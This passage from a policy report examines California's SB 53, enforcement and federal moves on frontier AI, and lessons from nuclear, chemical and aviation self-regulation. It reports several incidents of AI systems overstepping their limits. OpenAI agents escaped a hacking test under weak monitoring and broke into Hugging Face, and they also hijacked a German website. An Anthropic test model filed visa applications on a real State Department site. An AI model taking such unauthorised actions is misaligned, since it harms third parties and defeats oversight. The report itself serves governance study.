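Even if California had required a report, the public would probably not have seen it. CalMatters (2025) noted that the public cannot obtain incident reports through records requests, and that the versions for lawmakers and the governor may omit trade secrets. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary, without naming companies, of incidents that companies or the public reported under SB 53, so an event below the threshold may never appear in it.

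### What SB 53 can see inside a company

Peter Wallich, a policy expert who used to work at Britain's AI Security Institute, told Kahn and Forlini that most AI regulation was "fundamentally limited" because it did not cover models that companies use internally. SB 53 is a partial exception because it requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose.

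This duty might have drawn attention to OpenAI's research model before July, but only if OpenAI had assessed the right risk and described it frankly. The state receives a summary of the company's assessment but not the underlying evidence. Lawmakers had also removed these assessments from the public disclosure requirements.

The law's protection for employees may prove more useful. A company may not punish staff who work on critical safety risks for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable manager about what they have reasonable cause to believe is a serious danger. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel, give the employee monthly updates and show the reports to officers and directors every quarter, leaving out any director the employee accuses. The two OpenAI employees who reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring could have used such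 a channel. But the protection covers only certain staff, and lawmakers dropped contractors from it, which is odd given a contractor's part in Anthropic's incidents.

### The lawsuit against OpenAI

A duty to report does not compensate people harmed by an incident. The class action over the Hugging Face intrusion relies instead on California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, an older law against breaking into computers. The group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and the law firm Gerstein Harrow filed the suit in San Francisco, according to Duball. They cite SB 53 to support their argument that OpenAI cannot excuse itself by saying its agents acted autonomously.

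SB 53 helps the plaintiffs only indirectly, because only the Attorney General can sue for its penalties. However, the law treats an unsupervised cyberattack by a model as one of the ways a developer's conduct can lead to catastrophe, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that autonomy relieves the developer of responsibility. The law's duties are also in addition to those in other laws, so OpenAI could not defend itself by showing that SB 53 required no report.

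The harder question will probably be intent. The computer-fraud law applies to people who "knowingly" gain access without permission, and OpenAI did not know that its agents were inside Hugging Face until a week after the attack ended. The plaintiffs would have to persuade a court that the agents' knowledge counts as the company's, or that the warnings OpenAI had received were enough. If they lose on this, a company that watches its models less closely might have a stronger defense, which would be a bad incentive. Lawmakers could avoid this by making developers liable for failing to take reasonable care.

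### Enforcement so far

Nobody is known to have paid a penalty under any of the three laws for a failure of this kind. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the Hugging Face hack, but the Midas Project's accusation that OpenAI broke SB 53 twice is the fullest test of that law so far.

The first accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had not applied extra safeguards that its framework called for. OpenAI replied that these were necessary only for models with enough long-range autonomy. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also conceded it had no definitive way to measure this ability and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not rule the ability out, since an earlier and weaker model had already led global benchmarks for autonomous work. Nathan Calvin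 of Encode, which sponsored SB 53, thought the framework was unambiguous.

In September the group alleged that OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). This allegation should be easier to judge than whether a model is "autonomous enough" under a framework the company wrote, since the company can always dispute that. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish summaries of the risk assessments it carries out under its framework no later than the day it deploys a model, and anyone can check whether it has published them.

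Outsiders could make both complaints only because SB 53 requires companies to publish their frameworks. But an outsider can't take either complaint to court, and the Attorney General's office has many other laws to enforce. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

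### California's attempt to repair its law

In August, OpenAI called for California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reported that the company wanted the state to amend the law "to expand safeguards". OpenAI had reversed its position, but by then it could expect tighter rules whether or not it asked for them.

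Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed two related laws in September. SB 813 sets up a system for certifying independent organisations to assess AI models for safety. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), issued on 18 September, directs officials to study four changes to the state's safety laws: placing independent verifiers inside AI companies' laboratories, having outsiders verify the safety documents that companies file, requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, and widening the definition of a reportable incident to cover the kinds of loss of control seen that summer.

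The resulting recommendations, published on 18 November, go further than the order. The state would set baseline standards for all AI developers, instead of letting each company set its own, and would require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Officials could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and could limit how much AI systems work on designing their own successors (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The recommendations are not yet law, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

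A shutdown power would fill a gap, since SB 53 lets the state punish a company afterwards but not stop a model. It would need a clear trigger and a quick right of appeal to avoid the confusion that surrounded the federal order against Fable 5. There are also too few independent testers. California has until 1 May 2027 to publish its criteria for certifying them, four months after the deadline for companies in the White House accord to hire their own auditors.

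### The federal position

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, and Duball reported in September that Trump still opposed one. His administration has also tried to limit state AI laws. The Governor of California's *Trump’s AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (2025) warned that an order Trump signed in December 2025 "threatens to preempt state laws". An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, and California, New York and Illinois have kept theirs. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes New York's separate standard as in tension with the administration's wish for a single national law.

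The federal government can weaken SB 53 through laws or contracts, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. The contract exception could matter a good deal for companies that sell their models to the military.

The administration has moved closer to the states' approach to incidents. In October Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had failed to load a practice form, found the real one on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that the White House's task force then asked a senior defence official, Emil Michael, to design a process for developers to report incidents, as it had told them to do. The next day three federal agencies published voluntary practices for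 handling incidents.

SB 53 could make federal guidance of this kind enforceable under California law. The state may accept a federal law, regulation or "guidance document" in place of its own reporting rules if the federal standard is at least roughly as strict. A company that chose to follow the guidance instead of the state rules and then failed to do so would be violating state law. The October practices may not be strict enough to qualify, but a later version could be.

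The Federal Trade Commission is using its existing powers to investigate AI companies. CBS News reported in October that the commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer protection law, and Axios later reported that it had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and from people at other AI companies. The commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, so even without a new AI law, it might be able to act against a company that advertised careful monitoring and did not carry it out. Anthropic has warned that the inquiry could be costly and could change how it designs its models. A subpoena is not a finding of wrongdoing, and the commission's power to punish false claims does not require companies to disclose anything.

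Companies are also trying to shape what Congress does. On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating there. According to The Next Web, safety advocates considered it weaker than the main AI bill already before Congress. They had grounds for concern, since the people who evaluate models would need no licence and the government could block a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

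Going to court has some merit because it would let a company contest the evidence, a chance Anthropic did not have when the government withdrew Fable 5. But a government that had to prove a catastrophe was "imminent" would nearly always act too late. Before July, no official could have shown that OpenAI's test was about to cause a catastrophe, and the attack that followed was not one.

The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic replied that this wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. Precise wording matters more here than almost anywhere else in the bill, because a federal law that replaced the states' reporting duties with weaker ones could leave the country with less regulation than it has now.

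### The case against binding rules

Regulators may write rules for the wrong problem because AI changes so quickly. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes a dilemma in which acting early can entrench bad policy and acting late can leave people exposed. It defends SB 53 as a way out, because the law makes companies produce evidence that later rules can use. (One contributor to the report has since joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another contributor now works for the California office that receives the incident reports.)

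SB 53's first year supports both sides of this argument. Its definition of an incident was out of date within seven months, as opponents of early regulation might have predicted. But this happened because lawmakers had made the definition too narrow, not because they had acted too soon. They also required an annual review of which models and companies the law should cover, but left the definition of an incident out of that review. Giving a regulator limited power to update such definitions, as New York may have done, would handle fast change better than having no definition.

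SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. Eight members of Congress from California had called the dangers it addressed "hypothetical", and Newsom argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face incident. Nobody can know whether audits would have prevented the incident, but California would at least have had two more years to find and train auditors.

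Cost is a weaker objection for the companies these laws mainly target. A developer with $500 million in revenue can afford to publish a framework it has already written, and the Commerce Department's abandoned reporting rule would also have been a light burden. David Sacks, then a Trump adviser, worried that leading companies wanted complicated rules that only they could follow. California's revenue threshold largely addresses that concern, since smaller frontier developers need only publish basic facts about a model and report serious incidents. Mandatory outside testing would cost far more, so objections based on cost would then deserve a more careful answer.

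Officials' lack of expertise is a problem. California sends its reports to an emergency-services agency, and New York has given the job to a department that supervises banks and insurers. Neither has the AI Security Institute's experience of testing models. But a regulator can spot a missing document or a late report without matching the expertise of OpenAI's engineers. For harder judgements it could use certified outside experts, and SB 53 already allows California to pass incident reports to the federal government, which has its own testers. The EU's AI Office has the strongest powers of the three regulators, so it most needs staff who can use them.

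The strongest objection is that binding rules may lead companies to write down and reveal less. If a company can be fined for breaking its framework, its lawyers will prefer vague promises, and OpenAI's defence of GPT-5.3-Codex showed how an unclear condition can help a company. The Frontier Model Forum has a similar worry about near-misses.

SB 53 reduces this danger by keeping incident reports confidential and excusing honest mistakes. A law can reduce it further by setting some of the standards itself, as Europe does, because a company then gains little from leaving them out of its own policy. California's law also does not seem to have silenced companies in 2026, since OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed much more about their failures than it required. But OpenAI agents had also hijacked a German website in May, and Mission Local noted that the public learned of it only in September, from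 Reuters. No California rule had required OpenAI to disclose it.

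## Self-regulation in nuclear power, chemicals and aviation

The AI laws are too new to show how much difference a regulator makes, but older industries have decades of experience. American nuclear utilities inspect one another's plants, chemical manufacturers follow a shared code, and flight crews report their mistakes to a neutral agency. All three arrangements began after disasters, and they have had quite different results.

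### Nuclear power

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated wanted strict government standards, but it also told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit that they fund and whose board is mainly their chief executives.

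Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) is an in-depth history of what followed and treats it as a surprising success for self-regulation. The title describes the utilities' position after the accident. Another meltdown anywhere could turn the public against every nuclear plant, so even the best-run utility depended on the worst-run one to prevent accidents.

*Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, 2011) examined INPO as a possible model for the oil industry. At the time, INPO sent a team of about 20 people to each nuclear site every two years. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site and up to two more reviewing their findings. They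 looked at maintenance, engineering and training, and watched operators do simulator exercises.

INPO gave each site a grade from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president gathered the utilities' chief executives in private and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain why on the spot. A 5 meant a shutdown, though no site had received a 5 since the late 1980s. Executives sometimes lent staff to a struggling plant because its problems could affect them too.

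INPO's grades also affected what utilities paid to insure their plants against damage. Their mutual insurer charged the sites with the best grades less. No utility had left INPO, but one that did would have had to show the insurer how it would get equivalent oversight, and might have lost its cover.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, stood behind this system. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees slept on the job. INPO sent more inspectors and letters but was not satisfied with the owner's response. Its concerns prompted the NRC to order the plant to shut down. An industry panel convened by INPO then condemned the owner's plan for restarting, and several top executives lost their jobs. The case established INPO's reputation within the industry, but private pressure had not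 been enough until the NRC acted.

Nuclear plants have become safer since the 1980s, with far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns. INPO's contribution is hard to measure because all the utilities joined, leaving no non-members for comparison. The public cannot read INPO's assessments, and the Union of Concerned Scientists has asked whether an industry-funded body can be impartial. The secrecy is easier to accept because the NRC inspects the same plants and publishes its findings.

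INPO has about 300 staff and another 60 on loan, according to *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), an interview with one of its senior executives. Developers of new reactor designs have been more reluctant than established utilities to share information because they want to protect their intellectual property, so INPO is drawing up confidentiality agreements with some of them.

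The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* describes a March 2026 vote that, together with related changes, cuts routine inspection hours by 38%. The NRC justifies the cut partly by the industry's improved performance. The cut will test whether INPO's influence depends on the threat of tougher inspections by the regulator.

### Chemicals

The chemical industry tried a much looser arrangement. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and by 1990 only 14% of Americans had a favourable opinion of chemical companies. In 1989 the industry's US trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care, which required members to adopt ten principles and more than 100 management practices. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but could decide by how much. Companies also assessed their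 own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that ignored the code, but did not do so in the programme's first decade.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether this worked, using federal emissions records from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. The study weighted each chemical by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. For each year and line of business, it estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit, then measured how far each plant's emissions were above or below that.

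Members polluted more than comparable non-members when the programme began, and afterwards they improved more slowly. The difference in improvement was not statistically significant in a stricter analysis based on companies that joined or left during the period. Neither analysis showed any sign that membership helped. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, but the faster progress after 1990 came from non-members.

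A scheme without sanctions can attract poor performers because they gain the most from looking respectable. Suppose membership is worth 5 units to a clean company that already has a good name, and 15 to a dirty one with angry neighbours. Following the code would cost the clean company 2, because it already does most of what the code requires, and the dirty one 20. If the association enforces the code, the clean company joins and gains 3, while the dirty one stays out because it would lose 5. If nobody checks, the dirty company can join, change nothing and gain 15. Once outsiders realise that members are no cleaner than other companies, membership loses its value for the clean company too.

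Economists call it adverse selection when a dirty company joins a self-regulation program, and moral hazard when a member fails to make an effort. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses both as obstacles to self-regulation, along with free riding. The incentive to free ride also leads AI developers to withhold warnings from each other.

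King and Lenox's results only partly fit this explanation. Companies that joined after 1990 were much like the existing members, so there was no rush of polluters trying to avoid scrutiny. The founding members could not decide separately whether to adopt the code, because the association imposed it on all existing members.

Comparing members and non-members directly can also be misleading. If companies with unusually stubborn pollution were more likely to join, they might have improved slowly whatever the programme did. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to avoid this problem by looking at each company's other plants. Suppose local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care then costs Dow less, because it has to do some of the work anyway, but the pressure does not directly change what its Louisiana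 plant emits. Differences in membership that arise in this way can therefore help isolate the programme's effect on the Louisiana plant. The method assumes that a cleaner process at one plant does not make it much cheaper to clean up another, which may not always be true.

An early version of the analysis found no reduction in pollution relative to a plant's size. In the final estimates, for 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average. Plants were cutting this pollution by about 4% a year, so the increase offset nearly four years of reductions.

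The same two economists found a much better result for accidents. In their main estimate, membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. A different method put the reduction at only about two-thirds of an accident. The results for accidents and pollution may differ because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and stops production, whereas the neighbours breathe most of the pollution. A voluntary code may therefore work better when it prevents harm to the company itself.

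The association made outside certification compulsory from 2005, which should have dealt with the lack of checking. But *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found that it had no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants, and *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found none on accidents. These results are discouraging for the White House accord, which also relies on auditors and has no penalties, though they don't prove that audits are useless.

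The industry's own figures are more favourable. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Safety By The Numbers 2026* (2026) reports more than 2,000 outside audits since 2004 and a 24% fall in the most serious class of process accidents since 2017. But without a comparison with non-members, nobody can tell how much the programme contributed to the fall.

### Aviation

On 1 December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an air traffic control instruction while approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington. They descended too early and hit a mountaintop, and everyone on board died. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

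The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began in April 1976 to fill this gap. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, pays for the system but asked the space agency NASA to run it. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article by the pilots' association AOPA, says the FAA recognised that people would not trust a reporting programme run by the agency that could punish them. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) lists the system's four principles: reporting is voluntary, confidential and non-punitive, and the operator is independent.

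Anyone involved in a flight, including mechanics and cabin crew, can send a report to NASA. A safety analyst removes details that would identify the sender and looks for hazards. If something needs fixing, NASA alerts an organisation with the authority to fix it. NASA also puts many of the anonymised reports in a public database and prints extracts in a monthly newsletter, so pilots can learn from other people's mistakes.

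The FAA may not use a report as evidence against the person who sent it, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it will normally waive the penalty as long as the violation was inadvertent, the person reported it within ten days and the FAA has found no other violation by that person in the past five years. These rules give pilots a reason to report honest mistakes quickly without giving reckless pilots immunity.

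By April 2026 NASA had received more than 2.3 million reports. It says it usually receives over 10,000 a month, but in February it received 8,846, about half of them from airline and air-taxi pilots. It issued 36 alerts in February, or roughly one for every 250 reports.

Reporting to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) is voluntary and NASA does not verify the reports, so their number does not measure how dangerous flying is. NASA also concedes that nobody can count the accidents the system has prevented. The clearest evidence of its usefulness is that regulators have acted on the reports. ASRS reports helped shape the "sterile cockpit" rule of 1981, which bars crews from non-essential activities during critical parts of a flight. The rule had to come from the FAA because NASA could not make airlines follow it.

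### When self-regulation works

All of these schemes operated alongside government regulation. INPO and ASRS each worked in an industry with a strong regulator. Chemical companies had to obey environmental law, but no regulator enforced the Responsible Care code itself.

In other cases the government stepped back and relied on voluntary action. From 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The commission's chairman ended it during the 2008 financial crisis, calling it "fundamentally flawed". Electricity companies avoided federal rules on coal ash with their own voluntary plan. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of the waste. *Changing Business as Usual* draws on both cases to argue that self-policing can supplement government oversight but cannot replace it.

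From 2004 to 2009, offshore drilling workers died at more than four times the rate in US waters as in European waters, even though many of the same companies operated in both. Regulation and working conditions both differ between the two regions, so regulation may not explain the whole gap, but a company's own safety policy clearly wasn't the only factor.

Andrew King, one of the researchers who studied Responsible Care, later described what effective programmes have in common in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, published by Dartmouth's Tuck School. They have outside pressure, from campaigners or the threat of regulation, along with impartial checks and a forum for changing the rules. The three industries suggest a slightly longer list, which frontier AI meets only in part:

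| Condition | Nuclear power | Chemicals | Aviation | Frontier AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reputation | One accident threatens every plant | The public blamed the whole industry after Bhopal | Crashes put people off flying | Some, but a rival's failure can also win customers |
| Outside inspection | INPO and the NRC | Not compulsory under the code until 2005 | The FAA | Mostly by agreement with the developer |
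| Sanctions | Peer pressure, dearer insurance, NRC orders | Expulsion, unused in the first decade | FAA penalties, often waived for honest reporters | Fines in California and the EU; none under the accord |
| Protected reporting | Confidential assessments; lessons shared without the plant's name | Self-assessments sent to the association | Anonymised reports and limited immunity | Legal protection for some employees; a private channel for Forum members |
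| A regulator able to step in | The NRC can close a plant | Yes, but not to enforce the code | The FAA can suspend licences | The EU's AI Office; in the US, improvised use of export controls |

Who writes the standards also matters. The American Petroleum Institute set many of the oil industry's safety standards while lobbying against regulation. An industry representative told the oil spill commission that its standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator", a level that almost any company could meet. The government had adopted many of these standards as regulations, so the regulations had the same weaknesses. The planned AI standards body could avoid this problem by leaving lobbying to other organizations.

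### How far the comparisons apply to AI

People who work on AI governance have used these industries as models for some years. Sean McGregor's *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020) introduced the AI Incident Database and cited aviation as an industry that learns from collected records of failure. But the database relies heavily on press reports, so it lacks most of the near-misses that only insiders know about, the kind ASRS is best at collecting. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) looked to sectors such as air travel and power generation, where companies need a licence to operate. It called self-regulation an important first step, but said government intervention would be needed to create standards and ensure that companies met them.

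A reporting system like ASRS is probably the easiest of the three to copy. A neutral body could take confidential reports from AI companies' staff and contractors, remove identifying details and warn every developer that might have the same problem. Before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, it might have passed on the early signs that they were misusing OpenAI's network.

But anonymity would be much harder to protect in AI. When INPO removes a plant's name from a report, the plant could be any of dozens. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so a report about hundreds of agents escaping from a hacking test would identify one company and perhaps one team. Removing names would not be enough, so the protection would also have to include a ban on retaliation.

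Peer pressure is easier to organise among a few companies, because their chief executives can all meet in one room. But nuclear utilities faced little direct competition, as King and Lenox point out, so an engineer from one could inspect another without threatening its business. An Anthropic researcher inspecting OpenAI for two weeks would learn things that Anthropic could use, so inspectors for AI would need to come from outside the competing companies, as METR's do.

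AI also changes much faster than nuclear power. INPO's two-year inspection cycle suited plants that run for decades on a few designs, whereas a frontier model may be obsolete within months. Continuous access, like METR recently had at Anthropic, would suit AI better than periodic visits, though it takes more staff.

INPO bases its grades on wide agreement about what a well-run plant looks like. Its inspectors can count unplanned shutdowns and measure workers' exposure to radiation. There is far less agreement on how to test AI, and an insurer setting premiums from today's results would have little idea which developer was the better risk.

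The greatest difference between these industries and AI may be who gets hurt. A meltdown ruins the plant's owner, and pilots are on board the aircraft they fly. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital, the victims have no connection to the developer, and investigators may never learn which model the criminal used. Such harm resembles chemical pollution, where Responsible Care failed, more than a chemical explosion. Incidents like the one at Hugging Face are closer to an explosion, because investigators traced the attack to OpenAI and the company had to answer for it. Voluntary cooperation is therefore likely to work better against embarrassing accidents than against untraceable misuse.
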